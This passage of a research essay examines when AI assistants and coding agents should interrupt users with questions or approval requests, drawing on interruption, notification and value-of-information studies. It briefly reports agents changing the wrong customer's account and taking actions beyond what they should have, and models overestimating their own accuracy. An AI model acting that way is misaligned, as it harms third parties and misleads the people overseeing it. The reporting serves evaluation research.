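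The average is also a poor guide to a typical interruption. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, more than twice the average, so some very long absences must have pulled the average up. The average also excludes work that people did not resume that day. Workers caused slightly more than half of the interruptions themselves.

Counting the 23 minutes as time lost to each question would distort any estimate of time saved. In the trip example, one question would reduce the saving from 35 minutes to 12, and a second would turn it into a loss of 11 minutes. But the few seconds that Bailey and Konstan measured probably understate the delay in demanding work, because their tasks lasted only half a minute and left little to remember. One worker in the field study said he sometimes forgot what he had been testing and tested it again. A realistic estimate would require timing how long people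 take to regain their pace on long, complex tasks, which neither study did.

The office workers also told Mark and colleagues that interruptions about their current work were helpful, while those about other work were disruptive. The email experiment tested this three years later and found that questions on either subject had much the same effect on time and stress. An assistant's question may therefore be disruptive even when it concerns the person's current task. However, the supervisor's questions in the experiment did not help anyone answer the emails, whereas a question from a colleague or an assistant might help with the task.

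### Interrupting at natural breaks

How much a message disrupts someone depends partly on when it arrives. People working on a computer have natural breaks, such as between finishing one email and opening the next. In 1986, Miyata and Norman suggested that these were good moments to interrupt, because people no longer have to keep the last task in mind and have not yet started the next.

Adamczyk and Bailey tested a detailed version of this idea. First, 25 people watched recordings of computer tasks and noted where one step ended and the next began. The researchers predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps that many viewers agreed on, and the worst would be in the middle of steps that few agreed on. Then 16 other people edited documents, summarised video clips and searched for publications online. During most tasks, they had to choose a title for a news story in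 a full-screen window that appeared at a predicted best moment, a predicted worst moment or a random one.

| Rating | Worst moment compared with best | Random moment compared with best |
|---|---|---|
| Annoyance | 56% higher | 43% higher |
| Frustration | 49% higher | 20% higher |
| Time pressure | 55% higher | 37% higher |

People also rated the software as 43% more respectful of their task when it interrupted them at the best moments than at the worst. In their introduction, Adamczyk and Bailey call the difference in annoyance a 56% reduction, which would be a larger effect than a 56% increase from best to worst. That increase is equivalent to a 36% reduction from worst to best.

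The comparison with random moments matters more in practice, because a company that ignores timing will interrupt people at all sorts of moments, not always the worst one. With 16 people, this comparison found a statistically significant difference only in time pressure. Part of the effect may also be unrelated to natural breaks. At the worst moment in the video task, the window covered the clip while the narration continued, and many people turned down the sound to read.

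The moment of interruption did not significantly affect how long people spent on the task or how long they took to return to it. The researchers logged events only to the nearest second, so they could have missed small differences. *Investigating Episodes of Mobile Phone Activity* describes an earlier experiment in which people programming a video recorder resumed fastest when they were interrupted just before a new stage of the task.

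Bailey and Konstan's experiment is a stronger test than the email experiment because it was larger and both groups did exactly the same work. In the email experiment, people answered a supervisor's questions only in the interrupted set, so the extra work might explain the difference. In Bailey and Konstan's experiment, anxiety rose over the session by 11.7 points on a scale from 20 to 80 for people interrupted during tasks, and by 6.3 points for those who saw the windows between tasks. Interruptions during a task were also 64% more annoying on average, and the increase ranged from 31% for reading a passage to 106% for counting words.

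The two groups hardly differed in total time. A news summary added 28.3 seconds in the middle of a task, as calculated above, and 28.0 seconds between tasks, because people interrupted between tasks took longer over the summary itself but lost no measurable time on the tasks around it. The difference in time spent on the windows was not quite statistically significant, and Bailey and Konstan suspect that people would not hurry in the same way outside a laboratory. But in this experiment, as in Mark's, measuring only time would have missed most of the harm.

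People interrupted during tasks made about two errors in every ten tasks, while those interrupted between tasks made about one. The first group did just as badly on the tasks that were not interrupted. Bailey and Konstan suggest that these people were holding back some attention in case another window appeared. If so, an agent that might ask something at any moment takes up some of its user's attention even when it stays silent, and counting its questions can't measure this effect.

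All of this assumes that software can recognise a natural break. In Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment, a researcher watched a copy of each person's screen and sent the window by hand. Iqbal and Bailey point out in *Oasis* that researchers had always chosen the moments manually in such studies, so it was unclear whether a system could. Code editors are a promising place to try, because programmers mark some of their own breaks.

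### AI assistants that speak first

A proactive assistant offers help without waiting for a request. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one for five days with 15 professional developers doing their ordinary work in Fleet, a JetBrains code editor. The assistant suggested code quality improvements after a developer committed (recorded) a finished set of changes, after a developer declined an edit by the AI, and when a request to the AI seemed ambiguous. Each time, a small notice appeared, and the developer could open the suggestion, dismiss it or ignore it.

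The software logged 229 of these interventions. Developers opened 52% of the 155 that followed a commit. They opened 31% of the 39 that followed a declined edit and dismissed 62%; one developer said these felt "like advertisement". They opened 46% of the 35 that followed an ambiguous request, dismissed 23% and ignored the rest. These patterns stayed roughly the same over the five days, although the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8.

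The results fit the older research, but they don't isolate the effect of timing. Bailey and Konstan showed people the same windows at different moments, whereas this assistant offered different things at each one. It offered to review finished work after a commit, but after a declined edit it offered more help to someone who had just rejected its last attempt and might have been just as likely to refuse an hour later. The difference between commits and ambiguous requests is also too small to mean much, since there were only 35 ambiguous requests.

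Opening a suggestion doesn't show that it was worth the interruption. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, although 66% thought the assistant helped them finish tasks faster. Even after commits, almost half of the notices led to nothing, and one developer complained that dismissing them was annoying.

Kuo and colleagues also measured how long developers took to accept or copy suggested code after it appeared. The average was 45.4 seconds in conversations the assistant started and 101.4 seconds in those the developer started. This difference may overstate the time saved when the assistant starts the conversation, because 42% of the suggestions in the developers' conversations were example snippets that they had to adapt, compared with 15% in the assistant's, where most were ready to apply. Developers may also have asked about harder problems when they started the conversation.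 The statistical test was meant for paired observations, but the researchers drew random samples from the two kinds of conversation, so its result deserves little weight.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Xia and colleagues, 2025), an earlier laboratory study, compared a proactive assistant with one that waits to be asked. Eighteen computer science students each wrote three small programs, using a different version of a GPT-4 assistant for each. One version only answered requests. The other two also stepped in without being asked, for instance after the student ran the program, pasted in several lines of code or did nothing for 30 seconds. One of these two also showed a cursor where the AI was working and let students attach conversations to particular lines of code.

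| Version | Felt disruptive (1–7) | Student aware of the AI's actions (1–7) | Time to interpret the AI, per interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only answers requests | 1.56 | 6.56 | 34.5 seconds |
| Steps in without a visible cursor | 4.61 | 4.17 | 19.8 seconds |
| Steps in with a visible cursor | 3.78 | 5.44 | 18.7 seconds |

With both proactive versions, students needed about 15 seconds less to make sense of each thing the AI wrote or did. But they did not finish their programs significantly faster, and they felt much more disrupted. Judged by completion time alone, the three versions would have looked about equal. The visible cursor seemed to reduce disruption, but the difference between the two proactive versions was not statistically significant.

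The assistant stepped in 398 times. Students engaged with 53.3% of these interventions and ignored or failed to notice 34.7%. Pu and colleagues classified the remaining 12.1% as disruptions, in which the student turned to the AI's action, found it unhelpful, and dismissed or undid it. This definition undercounts disruptions, since a useful suggestion can also make someone lose their train of thought.

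Some natural breaks worked better than others. Students engaged with 73.1% of the interventions that followed a change of several lines and 66.7% of those that followed running the program. They ignored about half of those that came when they completed a block of code, because the assistant often just acknowledged the work and asked if they needed more help. The rule that offered help after a period of inactivity failed because the researchers had taken inactivity as a sign of low mental workload, but students who had stopped typing were often thinking hard.

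Pu and colleagues also report that disruptions were most common while students were writing the planned code, with 18 of the 55 disruptions across all three versions. But much of the students' interaction with the AI happened at that stage, and the rate per interaction was about 4.7%, slightly below the 5.5% average for all stages. The rate during debugging was only about 1.5%, which is better evidence that students welcomed help when a program had just failed. Some students wanted immediate feedback after an error, though others feared that it would make debugging more complicated.

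Both studies mostly concern offers of help, which a developer can dismiss without delaying the work. A question that an agent needs answered is harder to ignore, because the agent may stop until the person replies or continue on a wrong assumption. How often developers engaged with suggestions is therefore weak evidence of how they would respond to such questions, even at the same moments.

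## Telling a needed check-in from an unnecessary one

Counting unnecessary interruptions requires a rule for identifying them. A check-in, in which the assistant asks for information, a choice or an approval, is needed if its expected benefit to the person outweighs the burden on them. That burden includes the time to answer, any delay to the work it interrupts, and the strain.

### Judging a question by what the assistant knew

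A check-in should be judged by its expected benefit because the assistant must decide whether to ask before it knows the answer. Suppose an assistant works out travel dates from email threads and gets them right seven times in ten. It asks the user to confirm May 12 to 15, and the user approves the dates unchanged. The booking would have been the same without the question, but in three cases out of ten asking would have prevented a wrong booking, and the assistant could not tell in advance which cases those were. A company that removed every type of confirmation that users usually approve unchanged would remove this one too.

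Judging check-ins in hindsight can also overstate their value. An agent that asks about every step will eventually catch a mistake, but that does not make asking about every step worthwhile.

A question is certain to be pointless only if no possible answer would make a difference. According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive information value if the answer doesn't change what the assistant believes, what it is authorised to do, or how good its options are. Asking for approval can therefore be useful even when the plan stays the same, because a "yes" can give the assistant permission it lacked.

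A high approval rate is weak evidence that the questions were unnecessary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. If each prompt takes ten seconds, a hundred of them take about 17 minutes. The prompts save time overall if each of the three refusals prevents more than about 6 minutes of trouble. A refusal probably does if it stops the agent from deleting a folder of work, but probably not if it only stops it from creating a badly named file.

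This also assumes that people read the prompts. Anthropic suggests that reviewing them can become a habit. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Only 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A default approval doesn't show that the action was right or that the question was unnecessary.

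### Horvitz's thresholds for acting, asking and doing nothing

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, gave an early formal rule for deciding when a program should check in with its user. His example was LookOut, which read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

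The rule gives each option two values between 0 and 1, one for when the user wants the service and one for when they do not. These are invented values for illustration:

| Option | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Asking is slightly worse than acting if the user wants the service, because it adds a step, but much better if they do not. If p is the probability that the user wants to schedule, the expected values are

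act: p

ask: 0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p

do nothing: 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.4p

LookOut should choose the option with the highest expected value. Doing nothing and asking have the same expected value at p = 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or 29%, and asking and acting have the same expected value at p = 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or 86%. It should therefore do nothing when p is below 29%, ask when p is between 29% and 86%, and act when p is above 86%.

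The thresholds depend on the user's situation. If the user is busy and both values for asking fall by 0.1, LookOut should ask only when the probability is between 43% and 71%. If they fall by 0.2, asking is never the best option. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action also does more harm when someone is deeply focused on another task, so the probability must be higher to justify acting. LookOut let users set the values or the thresholds, and it learned how long to wait after a message was opened before offering help.

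### The value of an answer

LookOut did not know whether the user wanted any help. In the trip example, the user has already asked for a booking, so the assistant only has to choose between asking about the dates and booking its best guess. The value-of-information rule covers this choice. An assistant should ask a question if

expected value of the best decision after the answer − expected value of the best decision now > cost of asking

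Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of guessing the dates wrong, a wrong booking takes the user 40 minutes to fix, and answering a question about the dates takes 2 minutes. Without asking, the expected loss is 0.30 × 40 = 12 minutes. If the user's answer settles the dates, asking avoids that loss and takes 2 minutes, for a net saving of 10. Asking breaks even when the chance of a wrong guess is 2 ÷ 40 = 5%.

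DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove the same rule in terms of the chance of being right. An agent should hand a decision to a person when that chance is below

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

which is 95% here. No other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided that the agent's probabilities are accurate.

If the question breaks the user's concentration and takes up 7 minutes in total, the break-even risk rises to 7 ÷ 40 = 17.5%. At a 10% risk, the expected loss from guessing is only 4 minutes, so the assistant should not ask immediately. If the booking can wait, it should ask at a natural break in the user's work, when the question takes up only 2 minutes. This saves just 2 minutes compared with guessing, so if the harm from a delay is likely to outweigh that, for instance because the fare may rise, the assistant should book its best guess straight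 away.

Uncertainty alone does not justify a question. An assistant may have no idea which of two hotels a traveller would prefer, but asking is of little use if the traveller would be almost equally happy with either. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level will therefore ask too often about minor matters and too rarely about important ones.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models apply the rule themselves. At each turn, the model follows these steps:

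1. It lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It writes a few candidate questions that have a limited set of answers.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that answer.
4. It calculates how good its best action would be after each answer, takes the average, and subtracts the value of its best action now and the cost of the question.
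5. If the best question has a positive result, it asks that question and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing an animal, diagnosing an illness, recommending flights and shopping online. The alternatives were asking nothing, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide when to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold. The table shows Gemini's combined score for animals and diagnoses after subtracting a penalty for its questions. The right-hand column shows the best alternative after the researchers tried nine settings, so the comparison is demanding.

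| Cost per question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (asking nothing) |

The rule did best when the penalty for asking a question was fairly low. At the highest penalty, it did worse than asking nothing. That should not happen on average if the estimates are right, because the assistant asks only when the estimated benefit of an answer exceeds the penalty. The model probably overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues report that the rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, but some of the matches seem to be narrow losses. In online shopping with GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05, the rule scored 0.52 and asking nothing scored 0.54.

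One pair of games shows the advantage of the value-of-information rule over a confidence threshold. A correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. In the medical game, the model stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis when it used a 90% confidence threshold, but asked thirteen and got it right when it used the rule. In the animal game, it correctly guessed an alpaca with both methods, after eight questions with the rule and seventeen with the threshold. The researchers chose these games as illustrations, so the games do not show how often the rule does better.

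The method depends on the model's estimates of a question's value. In the customer-service tests where a version of the rule did not reduce demands on users' attention, Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between those estimates and the judge's scores.

### Searching first and checking along the way

When judging whether a check-in was needed, evaluators should consider what the assistant could easily have found out, as well as what it had already read. Otherwise, an assistant that never opened the user's calendar could justify every question about dates.

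Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model the choice between searching and asking. Suppose there is a probability r that the missing information is in the records, and each search has a probability s of finding it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

r × s × (1 − s)ᵏ ÷ [1 − r + r × (1 − s)ᵏ]

With r = 0.6 and s = 0.5, the chance of success is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third. So a question that would be unnecessary at the start can become needed after a few failed searches.

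The model assigns separate penalties to notifying the person, to the time they spend answering, and to each period a task remains unfinished. This changes the simple rule in two ways. An agent with other work may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while it continues. And when several agents share one person, the value of answering one question depends on which others are waiting, so no method of scoring each agent separately always gives the best order. In 864 simulated cases, a policy that accounted for how pairs of tasks delay each other had total penalties 18% to 31% lower on average than three common rules for when to ask. Wang and colleagues assume that the agents know their chances of success and that people always answer correctly, so the savings may be smaller in practice.

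Some check-ins are more valuable in long tasks, because later steps build on earlier ones. If an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of 30 and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo 27 steps. If the user checks after step 10, it has to redo only 7. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that times an agent's requests for confirmation to minimise the expected time spent checking, finding the error, correcting it and redoing the work. In a test with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes, tasks took 13.54% less time than when people confirmed only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the intermediate check-ins. The extra interruptions saved time in this experiment, but judging the agent only by how often it interrupted would have made it look worse.

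### False alarms and misses

Evaluators can score an assistant over many decisions using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people notice faint signals. Here, the signal is the need for a check-in, judged on the information available at the time.

| | Check-in needed | Check-in not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant asks | Hit | False alarm (unnecessary interruption) |
| Assistant stays silent | Miss (omitted check-in) | Correct silence |

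Suppose an agent reaches 1,000 points in a month at which it could ask the user a question, and a check-in is needed at 100 of them. Each miss wastes 10 minutes of the user's time, the net amount saved by the question about dates, and each false alarm wastes 2 minutes.

| Agent | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Always asks | 100 | 0 | 900 | 1,800 |
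| Asks selectively | 80 | 20 | 90 | 380 |

An evaluation that counted only unnecessary check-ins would give the silent agent a perfect score, even though its user would lose more than ten hours a month compared with the user of an agent that asks exactly when it should.

The best threshold depends on the base rate b (the share of moments at which a check-in is needed), the cost F of a false alarm and the cost M of a miss. For any piece of evidence, such as two conflicting dates in an email thread, the agent should ask if

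probability of the evidence if a check-in is needed ÷ probability of it if not > [(1 − b) ÷ b] × [F ÷ M]

In the example, the right-hand side is 9 × 0.2 = 1.8, so the evidence must be at least 1.8 times as likely when a check-in is needed as when one isn't. If only one moment in fifty needed a check-in, the evidence would have to be 9.8 times as likely. Either way, the agent should ask once the probability that a check-in is needed exceeds F ÷ (F + M), or about 17%. This is a different probability from the 5% in the trip example, which was the chance that the dates were wrong.

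The base rate also affects how well an assistant scores on a test. The selective agent makes 80% of the needed check-ins and asks at 10% of the other moments. Its question precision is 80 ÷ 170 = 47%. On a test where half of the moments needed a check-in, the same agent would have a precision of 89%.

*ProACT* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a balanced test of this kind for agents that take part in group discussions, with 1,622 moments at which the agent should speak and 1,622 at which it should stay silent. An AI judge scores whether the agent acted appropriately, avoided interrupting and was concise. An agent that never spoke would probably do very well on the last two scores, but it would act appropriately only about half the time. The balance is useful for comparing agents, but precision on this test would poorly predict precision in a real meeting, where most remarks probably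 need no intervention.

### What the calculation leaves out

All of these rules need probabilities, and models often misjudge how likely they are to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel, and then choose whether to act on the prediction or pass it to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). They also differed greatly in caution. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini passed half of its decisions to a person when that figure was about 53%, while several other models did so when it was above 91%. If an error is four times as bad as asking, a model should ask when its chance of being right is below 75%.

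Once trained to do the cost calculation, one model chose correctly almost every time, as long as the prompt stated the prediction's accuracy. Otherwise, the model made up a figure, and at the same four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. The arithmetic is easy to teach, but the model also needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be wrong. These models are fairly small or old, and newer ones may estimate this better.

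Sometimes an agent has no way to tell whether it needs to check in. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, show that if a search result looks the same whether one record matches or two, any agent will act without asking equally often in both cases. In a retail test, they added a second customer with the same name and zip code. When the search returned the wrong customer first, agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the search checked a street that the user knew, task completion stayed near its level with only one such customer.

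That example also involves harm to a third party, the customer whose account the agent changes, and a calculation of what the user gains and loses would leave that harm out. An evaluator can add harm to others to the calculation as a separate term, or require a check-in whenever an action affects them. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets Claude Code work without approval prompts on his own code, but reviews its actions himself when they touch other teams' work. This is one satisfied customer's account in the company's own publicity, so it doesn't show how common the practice is.

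In principle, the formula can handle irreversible actions by assigning a large enough loss to a mistake. If deleting a folder of photographs has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake, and the owner would give 500 hours to get them back, the expected loss is half an hour, far more than the time it takes to answer a question. But the assistant has to guess both numbers, and a small error in such a low probability can reverse the decision, so a fixed rule is safer for these actions. Zhao and Zhang propose that an agent should act only if each assumption behind the action has been verified, confirmed by the user, or disclosed while the action can still be undone. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when agents should hold back, an agent should similarly seek explicit confirmation of a risky action if nothing in the request suggests that the user has considered the consequences.

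People may also want to decide for themselves even when the assistant would guess right. Someone choosing a restaurant for an anniversary may enjoy the choice or feel that it should be theirs. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. The rule can count this wish as a benefit of asking, but the assistant has to learn it from the person. It should not infer from a long run of approvals that someone doesn't want to be asked, since Salerno and colleagues found that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. Dong and colleagues add that users should be able to decline a question and tell the assistant to continue.

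### Labelling check-ins in practice

Counting false alarms and misses requires labeling each moment as needing a check-in or not. These labels have four common sources.

| Source | Can avoid hindsight? | Can find omitted check-ins? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' ratings | Only partly | Only if users report them | Each request for a rating is another interruption |
| Dismissals and approvals | Yes | No | A click does not reveal the reason for it |
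| Expert review | Yes, if the outcome is hidden | Yes | Slow, and experts do not know what the user was doing |
| Judge models | Yes, if the outcome is hidden | Yes | They need checking against people |

Users know best how much a question disturbed them and whether they wanted to make the choice themselves. They are less reliable judges of whether the assistant should have asked, because they know the answer by the time they rate the question, and usually knew it from the start. A traveller who is sure of the dates may find a question about them silly, even though the email thread didn't make them clear. It seems best to ask users how disruptive the question was and to have someone else judge what the assistant could have known.

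Dismissals and approvals are easy to collect, but each can have several meanings. A person may dismiss a useful question because it came at a bad moment, or approve a harmful action because they have stopped reading. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Labels based on approvals would have marked those actions as correct and the requests for permission as unnecessary.

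The wording of a request can also make an informed answer impossible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of the reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Such a check-in may be needed and still fail, so labels should record separately whether the agent was right to ask and whether it asked well.

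Expert reviewers can follow the definition of a needed check-in most closely, because an evaluator can show them everything the assistant had at the time and hide what happened next. They can also review moments when the assistant stayed silent, though the number of such moments makes this difficult. Yang and colleagues greatly reduced the work by having several AI models label each moment first and sending people only the 694 cases that were ambiguous or on which the models disagreed. This method misses any mistake that all the models make in the same way.

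The judge model used by Zhang and colleagues avoids hindsight because it scores each question without access to the reply or the outcome. But the annotators checked only how it ranked pairs of questions, and a correct ranking doesn't show whether either question was worth the user's time. To find the point at which a question saves as much time as it takes, evaluators need measurements such as how long the user took to answer and how long a wrong booking takes to fix.

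A judge or an expert can find omitted check-ins only if the sample includes points where the assistant acted without asking. Reviewing only the tasks that users later corrected would introduce hindsight again, because even a reasonable guess sometimes turns out wrong, and reckless guesses that happened to be right would be missed. Sampling randomly from all the points where the assistant didn't ask avoids this. Since needed check-ins may be rare among them, evaluators can sample risky actions such as payments and deletions more heavily, then weight the results to match how often each kind of action occurs.

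## What happens when notifications are held back

If an evaluator finds that an assistant checks in unnecessarily, the obvious remedy is to make it interrupt less. Phones, email programs and hospital computers have interrupted people for much longer than AI assistants have, and researchers have studied what people do when those interruptions become rarer or stop. Most of this research concerns notifications, short alerts that a message or other news has arrived.

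### Batches and silence

Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, studied 237 smartphone owners in India, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. After a normal week, an app on each person's phone delivered notifications in one of four randomly assigned ways for two weeks: as usual, in a batch every hour, in three batches a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm), or not at all. The app held back only the alerts, so people could still open any other app and read their messages. They answered a survey every evening, and the phones recorded how often people unlocked them.

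| Average result | As usual | Hourly batches | Three batches a day | No notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress (1–7) | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42* | 2.94 |
| Productivity (1–7) | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94* | 4.50 |
| Anxiety (1–7) | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17* |
| Feeling of missing important notifications (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62* | 3.47* |
| Feeling interrupted by notifications (1–7) | 2.86 | 2.39* | 2.32* | 2.07* |
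| Phone unlocks | 57.3 | 50.0 | 37.2* | 46.0 |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from usual delivery. People who received three batches a day felt 0.40 standard deviations less stressed and 0.52 more productive, and unlocked their phones 35% less often. The paper's abstract lists "lower productivity" as an effect of batching, and its text mentions "greater stress", but the results table shows that both are misprints. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted and changed little else. People who received no notifications felt the least interrupted of all, but they were more anxious than people with usual delivery and no less stressed. Fitz and colleagues suggest that worrying about missed messages used up the attention freed by the lack of notifications.

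Three batches a day increased the feeling of missing something about as much as complete silence did. The researchers compared more than two dozen outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Another 108 people completed too few surveys to be included. Participants reported no awareness of the benefits when the researchers asked them several weeks later how the study had affected them. This makes it less likely that people felt better only because they expected to, but it also means a company could miss such a benefit if it only asked users whether a new schedule had helped.

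In a smaller study, *Productive, Anxious, Lonely*, Pielot and Rello (2017) asked 30 people to go without alerts on all their devices for one day and compared it with a normal working day. Half the participants had the quiet day first. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I felt distracted" fell from 2.6 on the normal day to 1.9 on the quiet day, and agreement with "I felt productive" rose from 3.4 to 3.9. But worry about missing notifications rose from 1.8 to 2.9, and the feeling of connection with their social group fell from 3.9 to 3.1. The average stress rating was 2.0 on both days, perhaps because relief from interruptions and worry about missing something cancelled each other out.

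Some of the worry was justified. Eight of the 30 participants said they had missed something important or urgent, and one had a friend who was angry about a forgotten conversation. Twelve said they had checked their devices more often than usual. Ratings for frequent checking also rose, from 3.1 to 3.5. However, the reported significance level matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

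Pielot and Rello had planned for a week without notifications, but shortened it because so many people refused to take part. *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a later trial that did last a week, randomly assigned some of its 205 participants to switch off notifications and logged their phone use. Those who did checked their phones as often and used them for as long as before, and they reported no improvement in productivity or distraction. Their checking felt less habitual, but their fear of missing out increased. These results agree fairly well with those of the no-notification group in India, and they cast doubt on the productivity gain that Pielot and Rello found over a single day. The most consistent finding across the three studies is that people without notifications worry more about what they are missing.

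Three batches a day would not suit every assistant. A notification that a friend has posted a photo loses little by waiting until 3 pm, but an agent that needs a decision at 9:05 would have to stop or guess for almost six hours. Batching makes more sense when the agent has other work to do in the meantime, or when nobody needs the work in question until the next day. People in the batching experiment could still look at their messages whenever they liked. The equivalent for an assistant would be a list of open questions that the user can check between batches.

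### Email without alerts

People who receive no alerts can still interrupt themselves. In *Notifications and Awareness*, Iqbal and Horvitz (2010) recorded 1,682 hours of computer use by 20 Microsoft managers and developers over two weeks. In the first week, the email program Outlook showed a small window for about seven seconds whenever an email arrived. In the second week, participants switched these alerts off.

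Most of the alerts had not sent people straight to Outlook. People received about three an hour. Four participants never switched to Outlook within a minute of an alert, and the other 16 did so after 26% of their alerts. Several said they could usually tell from the sender and subject whether an email could wait. When they did switch after an alert, they stayed in Outlook for 75 seconds on average, compared with 134 seconds when they went there unprompted.

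People visited Outlook 21.9 times an hour with alerts and 19.3 times without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. At these rates, alerts had prompted fewer than one visit an hour. An evaluation that counted only alerts would have recorded a drop from three an hour to none, even though people still left their other work for email almost as often.

The average combines two opposite changes. Without alerts, twelve people visited Outlook an average of 41% less often, while the other eight visited it 131% more often. The increase among the eight was in longer visits, not in glances of under ten seconds. One participant described forgetting to check email for a long time and then having a lot to catch up on.

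Part of this split would have appeared anyway, because email use varies from week to week, and dividing people by whether their visits rose or fell always produces two groups that changed in opposite directions. The study had no comparison group that kept its alerts for both weeks. But the survey also showed a split, with seven of the 18 respondents saying they had checked email more without alerts and six saying they had checked less. All but one of the 18 wanted the alerts back, including some who thought they had got more done without them.

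A likely explanation is that when an email program announces every message, people know that nothing has arrived as long as it stays quiet. Once they switch the alerts off, they can find out only by checking, and they may check many times when there is nothing new. The notification system does not count these self-interruptions because it did not start them.

Penn State's *Turning phones on silent may increase phone checking* reports a larger difference among 138 iPhone users, who checked their phones 98.2 times a day in silent mode and 52.9 times with sound and vibration on. People who scored high on fear of missing out checked about 120 times a day in silent mode. But Penn State does not mention random assignment, and people who already check constantly may need sound less.

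Users are likely to interrupt themselves to check on assistants too, and the people who watched their agents work during short waits were already doing something similar. If users can rely on an agent to ask when it needs them, they can leave it alone while it is silent. But if its developer suppresses questions to reduce interruptions, silence could mean either that the work is going well or that the agent is guessing, so careful users will keep checking. An evaluator who counts an agent's interruptions should also count how often the user opens its window without being asked.

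### Holding a message for a free moment

A delay of a few minutes avoids some of these problems. Under a policy called bounded deferral, the system holds a message that arrives while the person is busy and delivers it when they are free or when a set time limit runs out, whichever comes first. The limit depends on urgency, so an email about a meeting in ten minutes might wait at most one minute and a newsletter up to an hour.

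The benefit of holding back notifications depends on how soon busy people become free. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied this in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005), using recorded data from Microsoft employees. In the largest analysis, 113 people had set their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on their computer activity and whether there was a conversation nearby. Over three working days, they had 4,803 busy spells lasting 43 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 52 seconds. The great majority ended within one or two minutes.

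Horvitz and colleagues call these durations an upper limit on the wait, because a message can arrive partway through a busy spell. That is true of each spell but not of the average, because more messages arrive during long spells than short ones. If messages arrive at random times, the average wait for one that arrives during a busy spell is

(mean² + standard deviation²) ÷ (2 × mean) = (43² + 52²) ÷ (2 × 43) ≈ 53 seconds

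This is longer than the average spell, but still under a minute.

The researchers also compared the emails two people had received in a week with records of when they were busy. A four-minute limit would have reduced the number of alerts arriving at busy times from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to none for the other. For the second person's urgent emails, a limit of just over one minute would have been enough.

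These are calculations from logs, and nobody in the analyses received a delayed alert. They show that a free moment usually came soon, but not that holding alerts until then would have made people feel less stressed. They also depend on the definition of "busy". A rule based on activity at the computer may treat someone who has stopped to think as free, which is the mistake the proactive programming assistant made when it stepped in after 30 seconds of inactivity.

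Bounded deferral suits assistants' questions better than batching does, because the delays are short and the limit can reflect the harm from waiting. In the trip example, the question about dates takes up 7 minutes of the user's time in the middle of other work but 2 minutes at a natural break, so waiting for a break saves 5. If h is the chance that the user becomes free in the next minute, and c is what a minute's delay costs them, holding the question for another minute is worthwhile roughly when

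h × 5 > c

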